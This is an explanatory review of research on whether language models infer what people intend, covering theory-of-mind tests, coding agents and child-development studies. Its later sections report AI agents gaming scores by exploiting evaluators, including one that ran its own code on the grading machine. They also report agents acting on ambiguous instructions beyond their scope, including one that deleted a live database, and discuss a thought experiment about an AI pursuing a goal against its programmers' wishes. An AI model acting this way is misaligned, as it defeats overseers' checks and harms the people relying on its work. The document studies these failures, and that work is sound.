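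Andreas also reviews evidence from real text. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. In another experiment, researchers changed a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. A third study used questions to which most answers on the internet are wrong. A model's share of truthful answers rose from about 38 to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

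Both sides agree that text prediction gives a system only form. Andreas argues that form holds enough evidence of what people mean, because intentions cause text and leave regular traces in it. Bender and Koller accept that networks pick up a useful reflection of meaning, but deny that this reflection is meaning. The two sides therefore also disagree about how much a system has to recover. For Andreas, a unit that tracks whether a reviewer is pleased with a pair of trousers, and steers the text to match, represents one narrow intention. Bender and Koller would still ask what connects that unit to the trousers themselves.

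The experiments support Andreas on the narrower claim, since the networks did recover something about authors from text alone. But the intention to praise or complain has only two values, and dozens of words in a review may reveal it. The woman's message contains no clue about the school, so an assistant would have to look at her calendar or earlier messages, or ask her, to learn her goal. Requests for software also leave out necessary information, and so does the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which omits the fact that the car has to be there.

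Andreas also cautions that the experiments found representations of only limited aspects of belief and intention, which are useful for particular tasks but not general-purpose. A model learning from text can also infer the wrong hidden causes, Andreas warns, partly because different causes may explain the same text equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when inferring rewards.

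### From answering questions to acting on the answers

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story about a false belief. Sally puts her marble in a basket, and while she is away someone moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that she has a false belief. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language models correctly answered written versions of this test, while other researchers found that small changes to the story could make them fail. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally can see the marble, and a model that still answers "the basket" may just be repeating a familiar story. Even answering the original story correctly may only require the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

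Later studies test whether models use what they infer about people. Suppose a story mentions that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, and a shopper takes the carton to the till. Researchers can ask a model whether she knows the milk is sour, what she will do next and whether her behaviour is reasonable. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared answers to these kinds of questions on a test called SimpleToM. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified what characters knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers to each question would have scored about 50 per cent, so the model must have been making a systematic error, perhaps by predicting what the characters would do if they knew everything the reader knows.

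A reminder about the character's mental state raised the score for predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Showing the model an answered example from a related story raised it to 66.0 per cent, but lowered the score for judging behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so their results are weak evidence about leading ones. They do show that a model can fail to use a fact about someone's mind that it can easily state. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 models that process both images and text. Instructing these models to reason about others' beliefs at a particular depth did not reliably change how they behaved in a coordination task. Most failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and partners often failed to act on the signals they received.

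Leading models do better when they have to bring about a belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters a specified list of beliefs. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for instance, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. The harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once. Six models attempted 600 tasks, which were also divided among 40 people so that one person attempted each. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only model to outperform the people. However, it was less consistent than the people when the same tasks were placed in different settings, such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception.

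Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a set of questions about a finished story. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the questions correctly in 355 but achieved the goal itself in only 209. GPT-5 answered all the questions correctly in 338 and achieved the goal in 350, but these were often different tasks. In 74 tasks, it produced the required beliefs but then got a question about the matching story wrong. Question-and-answer scores were therefore a poor guide to what it could do. But the characters always went where the model sent them, and the tasks covered only beliefs, not desires or intentions.

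### Finding out what someone wants

In those tasks, the instructions stated everything the model needed to know. An assistant usually has to find out what a person knows and wants. Moore and colleagues tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target has its own preferences about these and knows only some of the facts. Revealing nothing leaves the target with its original choice, and revealing everything moves it to another proposal the persuader doesn't want, so the persuader has to reveal only the facts that will lead this particular target to the proposal the persuader does want.

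In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other the persuader had to ask or infer this. The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and did not respond to rhetoric. The second experiment used people role-playing assigned values, and the third used people with their own values. The table shows the success rates of human persuaders and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

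| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

When it had to discover the target's state of mind, o3 did no better than chance against the program. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts. With human targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders. However, its leads in the hidden conditions were not statistically significant, and the 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values less than once every two games.

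Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around what they think. To support this, they calculated how the program would have responded to the messages that human targets received. In the same hidden condition, it would have been persuaded in 2 per cent of games, whether the messages came from o3 or from human persuaders. People are easier to persuade than the program, but not necessarily because they are gullible. They volunteer information, and in about a fifth of games they made a better choice for themselves than the program would have. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, including weak planning over several steps and an unusually uncooperative partner. Newer models have since replaced o3, so the study's lasting result is that success at influencing people is poor evidence of understanding them.

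Competitive games can also test this, because a player who anticipates an opponent should win more. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two such games with 251 people and 2,099 model players, each a separate run of one of four models. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did without any special prompting. The three older models earned less, but all improved when the prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

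That improvement did not always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average winnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round even though it predicted the employer's moves worse than chance. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) more directly separates winning from understanding. It used a two-choice game of hide-and-seek against programs with explicit beliefs about the other player, so the researchers knew what an opponent believed in every round. GPT-5.4's estimates of those beliefs were less accurate than a constant answer of 50 per cent. In a separate set of 54 decisions, giving it the correct beliefs raised the number of times it chose the best action from 36 to 52. A player can win with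 bad estimates, because the best choice is the same whether the opponent has a 51 or a 99 per cent chance of picking the left-hand spot. The game is very simple, and a model could use a supplied belief by following a one-line rule.

The studies used different models and tasks, but several suggest that models are better at using information about people's minds than at gathering it. Llama improved when it received a reminder, o3 when it could see the target's values, and GPT-5.4 when it received the opponent's beliefs. GPT-5's success in moving characters between rooms also fits this pattern, because nothing about the characters was hidden. GPT-5's results against the employer program may be an exception. If the pattern holds for assistants, one that knows about the school run will probably choose a suitable time for the meeting, but one that receives only the woman's message may not think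 to ask.

### The same verdict with different motives

Most of these tests concern beliefs or immediate goals. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding of motives, with 600 multiple-choice questions about 200 described people and situations. The best of 29 models, GPT-4o, scored 80.89 per cent, while human annotators agreed with the intended answers 93 per cent of the time. Models had particular trouble with motives of love and belonging. Prompting them to reason step by step mostly lowered their scores, apparently because they favoured the most logical motive, while people chose the one that best fitted the situation. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that when models predicted people's choices between gambles, step-by-step reasoning made the predictions more rational but hardly closer to what people chose. All the models date from before mid-2025.

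A multiple-choice score doesn't show how a model's judgment of someone's motives differs from a human's. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared these judgments in more detail. In their scenario, a doctor named Bauer discovers that a colleague has been billing a health insurer for treatments that never happened. Bauer either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Respondents rated Bauer's moral character and four kinds of motive on a six-point scale. The human ratings came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. Five models each supplied 200 simulated respondents for every version of the scenario.

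The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of Bauer's character. Against the smaller human sample, the correlations between average ratings ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, although each is based on only four averages. People and models both rated Bauer's character higher when Bauer reported the fraud, but they gave different explanations for why Bauer did it. The table shows how the average ratings changed between silence and any kind of report, again using the smaller sample.

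| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others (prosocial) | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People saw Bauer as a doctor who did their duty and might also have had a grudge. They did not take reporting the fraud as a sign that Bauer wanted to help others, but every model did. People also thought less of Bauer's character when they suspected that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. The match in rankings was also imperfect. Llama-3.1-8B gave almost the same character rating for staying silent as for going to the newspaper, even though its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human averages.

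Wu and Dreher acknowledge several limits to their study. They used one scenario in English and five models, and did not register their analyses in advance. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort the measured links between motives and character. Respondents rated motives and character together, so the data cannot show that people or models first infer a motive and then judge the character. The study also does not establish why the models gave more charitable ratings, which could be due to their training text, later training, how they interpreted the prompt or how they used the rating scale.

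The models' account of Bauer is not necessarily wrong either, because Bauer is fictional and has no true motive for the ratings to match. The study shows only that the models rated this act differently from the people they were simulating. That difference could matter when, for example, a man asks an assistant to help him report a colleague. A model that readily assumes good motives may write a stronger complaint than the facts support, whereas a human friend would first ask whether the two had fallen out.

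### What behaviour can show about an implicit human model

Success on a behavioural test shows that a system can do the task under the tested conditions. It is also evidence of an implicit human model if the test rules out easier ways to succeed. The game against the rational program comes close to ruling them out, because neither rhetoric nor a flood of facts works. Xie and colleagues recommend tasks in which a player who tracks beliefs would choose differently from one who only reacts to past moves. Testing a system in many settings also helps, because a shortcut that works in one setting, such as a hotel, may fail in another, such as a wedding.

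Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may succeed when given a reminder or a different prompt. Saxena and colleagues add that such an improvement does not prove the model had the necessary knowledge all along, and that a model may have the ability even if its errors persist.

A model's answers never fully identify the process that produced them. Researchers can learn more by changing something inside the network and seeing how its output changes, as they did with a unit that tracked whether reviews were positive. This can show that a representation exists and affects what the model writes. But it requires access to the network, and so far the results that Andreas reviews cover only small parts of what people believe and want.

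A user can test for one level of intention at a time without seeing inside the system. Suppose an assistant receives the message about the three o'clock twice, once after an email about the school run and once after an email about unfinished slides. If it moves the meeting to tomorrow in the first case and to half past four in the second, which gives her enough time to finish the slides, it is responding to her goal as well as her words. The test would not show whether the assistant had pictured her at the school gate or had merely learned that parents are busy in the afternoon. A user could tell these apart only when the rule about parents gave the wrong answer.

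## Inferring what a request leaves out, and acting on it

Suppose the assistant moves the woman's three o'clock meeting to a quarter past three, and she misses the school run. It may have failed to infer that she had to leave the office. It may have been unsure when she would be free again and picked a time without asking her. Or it may have correctly inferred what she needed but kept the meeting on the same afternoon because its training had rewarded it for doing so. The outcome is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An assistant that failed to infer her plans needs better evidence about her day or more skill in using it. One that guessed needs an incentive to ask. More information about her would not help an assistant that had already inferred what she needed and did something else.

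Many tests of these failures use coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs until they judge a task finished. Software suits these tests because researchers can specify in advance what the finished program must do, including things the user never mentioned, and check automatically whether it does.

### Requirements that nobody stated

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible instruction can lead to a bad result. In its example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the response has been lost, so an agent that simply follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The owner didn't mention this danger because they didn't know about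 it, but an agent can discover it by reading the payment records.

Liu and colleagues distinguish the stated requirements, which are what the user asks for, from the true requirements, which are what the finished work has to do. They argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of the true requirements rather than as its objective. To measure how well agents do this, they built TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing machine-learning experiments.

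Each task has five true requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The user's opening message covers at most two of them, and none in 39 per cent of tasks. A language model plays the user, who may be wrong about the cause of a problem and says "I do not know" when asked something such a person would not know. If the work fails, the user describes a visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four attempts.

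The researchers compared this partial instruction with a full one that spelled out all five requirements. They also tested the partial instruction with a prompt that forbade agents to infer anything the user had not requested. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which eight leading models met all five requirements.

| Model | Partial instruction, inference forbidden | Partial instruction, treated as evidence | The same, after up to four attempts | Full instruction |
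|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

On the first attempt, success was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The models could complete most of the projects with the full instruction, so lack of programming skill does not explain the difference. The drop is large partly because missing one requirement fails the whole task. The share of individual requirements met fell by less, between 23.4 and 42.5 points.

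Models that treated the instruction as evidence met 15.7 to 34.1 points more of the requirements on their first attempt than they did when they were told not to infer anything. The gain is large, but the comparison prompt was unusually restrictive, telling agents to leave defects alone even where fixing them would improve the project. The comparison shows that inference is valuable, but not how much an agent with an ordinary prompt would gain from being told to infer more.

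The tasks are also harder than typical requests, because Liu and colleagues designed each one to have a gap between what the user says and what the project needs. They also examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, and in 56 of them the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later, sometimes from errors that had already appeared. The eight models in the table include none from Anthropic, Google or the newer GPT-6 series, so the figures may understate what the best agents can now do.

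### Why evidence goes unused

Complaints from the user had a limited effect. The eight models fixed 45 per cent of the reported problems on the next attempt and 15 per cent on the one after that. They left the other 40 per cent unfixed after both attempts, although they met 84 per cent of those requirements when given them in writing.

The difficulty seems to be inferring a general rule from a symptom. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a response but never released its network connection. The program must release the connection whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent may fix and test only the case the user reported, then conclude that the problem is solved, leaving the user to discover the other cases.

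Liu and colleagues also audited 100 failed attempts, drawn from the eight leading models and four small ones, and gave each a main cause:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
| The agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent did not fix it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported instance and missed the rule | 11 |
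| The agent acted on the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same command | 24 |

Most of these are failures to infer what the person needs. The 21 attempts in which the violation appeared on screen are harder to classify, because the agent may have overlooked the line in a long printout or noticed it and carried on. It probably overlooked the line, since ignoring it would make the work fail and gain the agent nothing.

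Liu and colleagues required three models to investigate the project and write a plan before editing any code, but none of them completed more tasks as a result. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan. In theory-of-mind tests, too, models tend to use information better than they gather it.

### Asking instead of guessing

Asking the checkout's owner questions would not have helped, because the owner did not know about the double charges. Often, though, the user does know the answer. If someone tells an agent to delete "the old branch" and the project has four old branches, the agent only needs to ask which one.

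Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents handle instructions like this. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, each with 32 wordings that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or one other people relied on. The correct action for each task was the same in every wording. Five combinations of model and agent software carried out the tasks without anyone approving individual commands.

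The agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of cases, or 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9 per cent of their actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6 per cent for the vaguest instructions.

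A careful employee hesitates more when a mistake would be serious, but these agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 per cent). Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test version of PocketOS's software reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

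Agents asked more questions as it became less clear what they should act on, but not as the potential damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that this kind of ambiguity gives an agent a specific question to ask, such as "which branch?", whereas danger alone does not. The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own agent program but in only 10.5 per cent in another program, OpenCode. The study used mostly small models, so its exact rates may not apply to leading ones.

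Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completing tasks favours acting over holding back. Assistants trained to stay uncertain about a person's goal would have more reason to ask. But an agent can also ask too often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that many requests are unnecessary and that people may stop reading them.

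To ask a useful question, a system must also notice what is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made 750 short programming problems ambiguous, for example by removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The best of eleven agents, GPT5-Coder, identified 66.1 per cent of the missing conditions in its first reply and recovered 95.1 per cent over a whole conversation. The problems were small and self-contained, and the user was scripted, which makes the missing information easier to spot than in a real project.

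Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger jobs in *SWE-Clar*. They adapted 100 software projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid the freelancer at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client who knows the complete requirements. It then has to build the software without further contact. A project passes only if it meets every requirement.

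GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 of the 100 projects, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, passing 39. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5 per cent of individual requirements, but the project pass rate matters more to a client who needs the whole program to work.

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna under three conditions to measure the value of asking questions. It passed 6 per cent of projects without contacting the client, 49 per cent after asking questions, and 75 per cent when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed most of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements. The remaining 26 points depended on information that the client would have supplied if asked, and 25 per cent of projects failed even with complete information. GLM-5.3 Flash had a similar pattern, with pass rates of 5, 39 and 71 per cent.

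The agents stopped asking too early. Although they were instructed to clarify important details, they finished the typical conversation with full information about only 33.6 to 53.7 per cent of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. They also misunderstood some of what they learned. After the client had fully explained a requirement, 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the agents' answers about it were still wrong.

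Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash did worse when they could ask the client questions throughout development, passing 26 and 13 per cent of projects, down from 49 and 39. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had abandoned with the current requirements. A human freelancer might avoid this by keeping an up-to-date list of what the client wants.

### Why a correct answer can accompany failing code

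Li and colleagues also compared what agents could explain with what they built. After each conversation with the client, the researchers started two separate runs from the record of that conversation. In one, the agent wrote the software. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted (512 across the 100 projects), and another model graded the answers. For 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the code failed the requirement's test.

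The agents' behavior has more ordinary explanations than knowing what the client wanted and not caring. The run that wrote the code did not include the questions. Being asked how a program should handle damaged data also brings the issue to mind, while someone writing the program has to remember it among hundreds of other details.

Some failures are coding mistakes. In one project, Luna correctly answered that damaged records should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its code first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. A programmer who intended to follow the client's rule could easily make the same mistake.

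The reverse mismatch also occurred for 35.7 per cent of requirements, where Luna's answers were incomplete but its code passed. In another project, for example, its answer left out what should happen when a search finds nothing, but its code handled the case correctly. An answer is therefore an imperfect record of what the agent understood while coding. The agents could not see the acceptance tests, so they could not tailor their code to the tests at the client's expense.

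If an agent were indifferent to a requirement, its errors would tend to benefit it, for example by saving work or raising its score, and would occur even when it had stated the requirement moments earlier in the same run. Accidental errors should be more scattered, and an agent that cared about the requirement would try to fix one after seeing a failed test reveal it.

The gap between explaining and building still matters more as models improve. GPT-6 Astra gave a correct answer for about two-thirds of the requirements that its code failed, compared with about a third for Luna. The other seven models fall in between. As a model understands its clients better, a larger share of its remaining failures must have other causes.

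### Understanding an intention without being moved by it

Some researchers have long worried that a very capable system might understand people perfectly and still not do what they want. In one thought experiment, programmers give a superintelligent AI the goal of making people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion, describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects such an AI to respond to protests. It would understand them and recognise that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had given it the goal of doing what its programmers wanted.

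The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A sufficiently capable system can work out what people meant by the goal they gave it.
2. What a system does depends on its goals as well as on what it knows.
3. People choose those goals while the system is still too limited to understand what they mean, and while their own understanding of their values is incomplete.
4. Discovering that a goal was a mistake does not by itself change the goal.
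5. A system can therefore understand what people want and still act against it.

People are an example of the fourth step. They know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraception. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in an essay that telling a system to do what its programmers mean would still require someone to build that goal into an early system that did not yet understand the words.

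Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have changed the situation. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to fail to understand human values, and that making a system care about those values is a separate problem. But he identifies a third problem between the two, which is producing a function that people can use to judge how good or bad an outcome is. A system that understands human values might still not help with this, because it could lie or stay silent.

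Barnett says that MIRI's researchers treated this third problem as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. But GPT-4 usually did what people intended and gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good. Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, although he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

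Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get something complicated into a system's preferences, not just into its predictions. Another critic pointed out that a programmer could also tell an AI to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is short, but it would not make the AI act on the answer.

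Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone knows little about the decision and may be much less capable than the AI, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share all its knowledge. This also weakens the third step of the argument. Language models learn to predict text first, so developers who then make them helpful are shaping the goals of a system that already understands many of the relevant words.

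Others asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. One participant, VojtaKovarik, suggested that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real question is whether more powerful ones will do so robustly. They would have to keep caring in new situations and under much greater pressure to achieve results, without also caring about other things, such as making accurate predictions. This is a better question than whether a machine cares in some deeper sense, because it can be tested. If a system acts on an intention, that intention should still affect its behavior when its training pushes it to act differently.

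TiGanEval bears on only part of this dispute. A model that reads about a customer who paid twice for one order will probably say that this is bad, but an agent writing a retry module for the checkout has to realise for itself that customers will pay twice. So being good at judging outcomes described by someone else, which is central to Barnett's case, is not enough to make an agent reliably do what people intend. However, the agents in TiGanEval mostly failed because they mishandled evidence, and the MIRI argument is about systems that would handle it well.

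### When the score and the intention conflict

Reward hacking comes closer to testing the argument. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, uses the term for systems that improve their score by exploiting flaws in the measurement instead of improving what it was meant to capture.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tools and tasks that allowed such exploits. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions. Others took shortcuts that targeted the evaluator's method of measuring performance, as the evaluation organisation METR had reported of OpenAI's o3. The two Claude models completed 86.2 and 88.5 per cent of the tasks, so a model can be capable without exploiting the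 scoring.

Training may explain some of the variation. *EvalSafetyGap* contrasts DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had received additional reinforcement learning, with a sibling model, DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of only 0.6 per cent. A single pair of models cannot establish that the additional training caused the difference, but the difference is what one would expect if rewarding a model only for passing a check taught it to prioritise passing over the check's purpose. The survey also warns against combining exploit rates from different tests, because the rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what the agents can see.

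An exploit rate is also weak evidence of what a model understood. A model told to make the tests pass may think that is all the user wants, in which case it has failed to infer the intention. An exploit supports the argument that a model can understand an intention without being moved to act on it only if the model recognised that the user wanted something else and pursued the score anyway.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) looks for signs of such a choice in agents that repair faulty systems. Its judge, GPT-6 Astra, gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of at least 0.85 typically mean that the agent devised a way to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for instance by restoring the system temporarily instead of fixing it for good. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own code on the machine that graded its work.

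An agent that restarts a failing server just before an inspection probably knows that the server will fail again, but it might believe that a restart is all the user needs for now. A judge that reads only the transcript may be unable to tell which is true.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before they submit their code. A judge separately scores whether the model assesses its solution against the intended task and whether it identifies a way to exploit the difference between that task and the scoring. If a model wrote that its code did not do what the user wanted and then explained why the code would pass anyway, this would be strong evidence that the model understood the user's intent but did not act on it.

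In the study's coding environment, models visibly exploited the scoring only once direct probing could also detect that they had learned how to exploit the evaluator. This suggests that the exploits were not just luck. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen that knowledge, but safety behaviour partly stopped them from using it, so a model can know about a loophole without exploiting it.

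These findings support the second step of the argument, that knowledge alone does not determine what a system does. They give less support to the idea that an AI will pursue a single mistaken goal whatever people say. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, even the model with the highest exploit rate exploited the scoring in only a minority of runs, and some models never did. How much weight a model gives to the user's intention over a score seems to vary with the model and its training, so developers can try to increase it.

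*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report whether an agent still behaves the same way after they close the loophole. If the agent then does the task properly, it was able to do so all along and took the shortcut anyway. If it fails, the exploit may have hidden a lack of skill. Asking the agent in the same run what the user wanted, before it learns that anyone has noticed the exploit, would help show whether it misunderstood the request.

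## What a person's effort reveals

A year of visits to two cafés can show which one a person prefers without showing how strong the preference is. The distance they walk to the one they prefer is better evidence of that. Someone who passes three other cafés on the way to their favourite probably cares more about it than someone who always stops at the nearest one.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, call this everyday reasoning a naive utility calculus. It is naive in the sense that people use it without having studied economics. According to the theory, people expect one another to choose the action with the highest utility, which is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of the action:

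U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

Suppose reaching café A takes a person 5 units of effort and reaching café B takes 1, measured on the same scale as the rewards R_A and R_B. If the person goes to A, then R_A − 5 must be at least R_B − 1, so A is worth at least 4 more to them than B. If a fitter person needs only 2 units to reach A and still needs 1 to reach B, the same choice implies a difference of at least 1. An observer who knows only the distances can't tell which conclusion to draw.

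The effort a person accepts to reach a goal sets a lower limit on what it is worth to them, and the effort they refuse sets an upper limit. If a flood raises the effort of reaching A to 8 and the first person goes to B instead, A is worth at most 7 more to them than B. Together, the two choices place the difference between 4 and 7. These limits hold exactly only for people who never make mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, someone who thought A was worth only 3 more than B would still sometimes walk to A, so an observer would need to watch for longer.

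### What infants expect

People seem to link effort with value before they can talk. In *What's worth the effort*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 24 ten-month-old infants. In the first, the infants watched an animated red character that could jump over barriers to reach two others. It jumped a low barrier to reach one but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. It approached and refused both characters equally often and made the same sounds, so only the height of the jumps suggested which it preferred.

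The barriers then disappeared and the character chose between the two. Infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it went to the one it had worked less hard to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the other. Developmental psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise, which would mean the infants expected the character to choose the one it had worked harder to reach.

The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of equal length but different steepness, so path length could not explain the result. The difference was smaller (30.5 versus 27.1 seconds) and statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It also appeared only among infants who saw the less expected choice first. The evidence for the effect is much stronger when the two experiments are combined. However, the harder route always took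 the character higher, so the infants could have been tracking height rather than effort in general.

### Whether someone can't or won't

In an example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies, or the wall may be so easy for her that even a mediocre cookie is worth the jump. To tell which, an observer needs to know something about her tastes or her ability.

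Five- and six-year-olds can infer what a person likes from the effort each choice takes, and can also infer the effort from what the person likes. In one experiment, a puppet called Ernie chose a banana over a watermelon slice when both were on a low box. When the banana was on a tall box that was tiring to climb, he took the watermelon. Although he had picked each fruit once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. In a control condition, the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, so both were equally easy to get. Only 7 of 16 children then gave the corresponding answer, about what guessing would produce.

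Another experiment tested the opposite inference, from preferences to ability. Children learned that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the low box, and both took the cracker, without trying to climb, when the cookie was on the tall one. Asked who couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. Only he had a reason to climb, so his settling for the cracker suggested that he couldn't. In a version with flowers and leaves, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 chose Grover.

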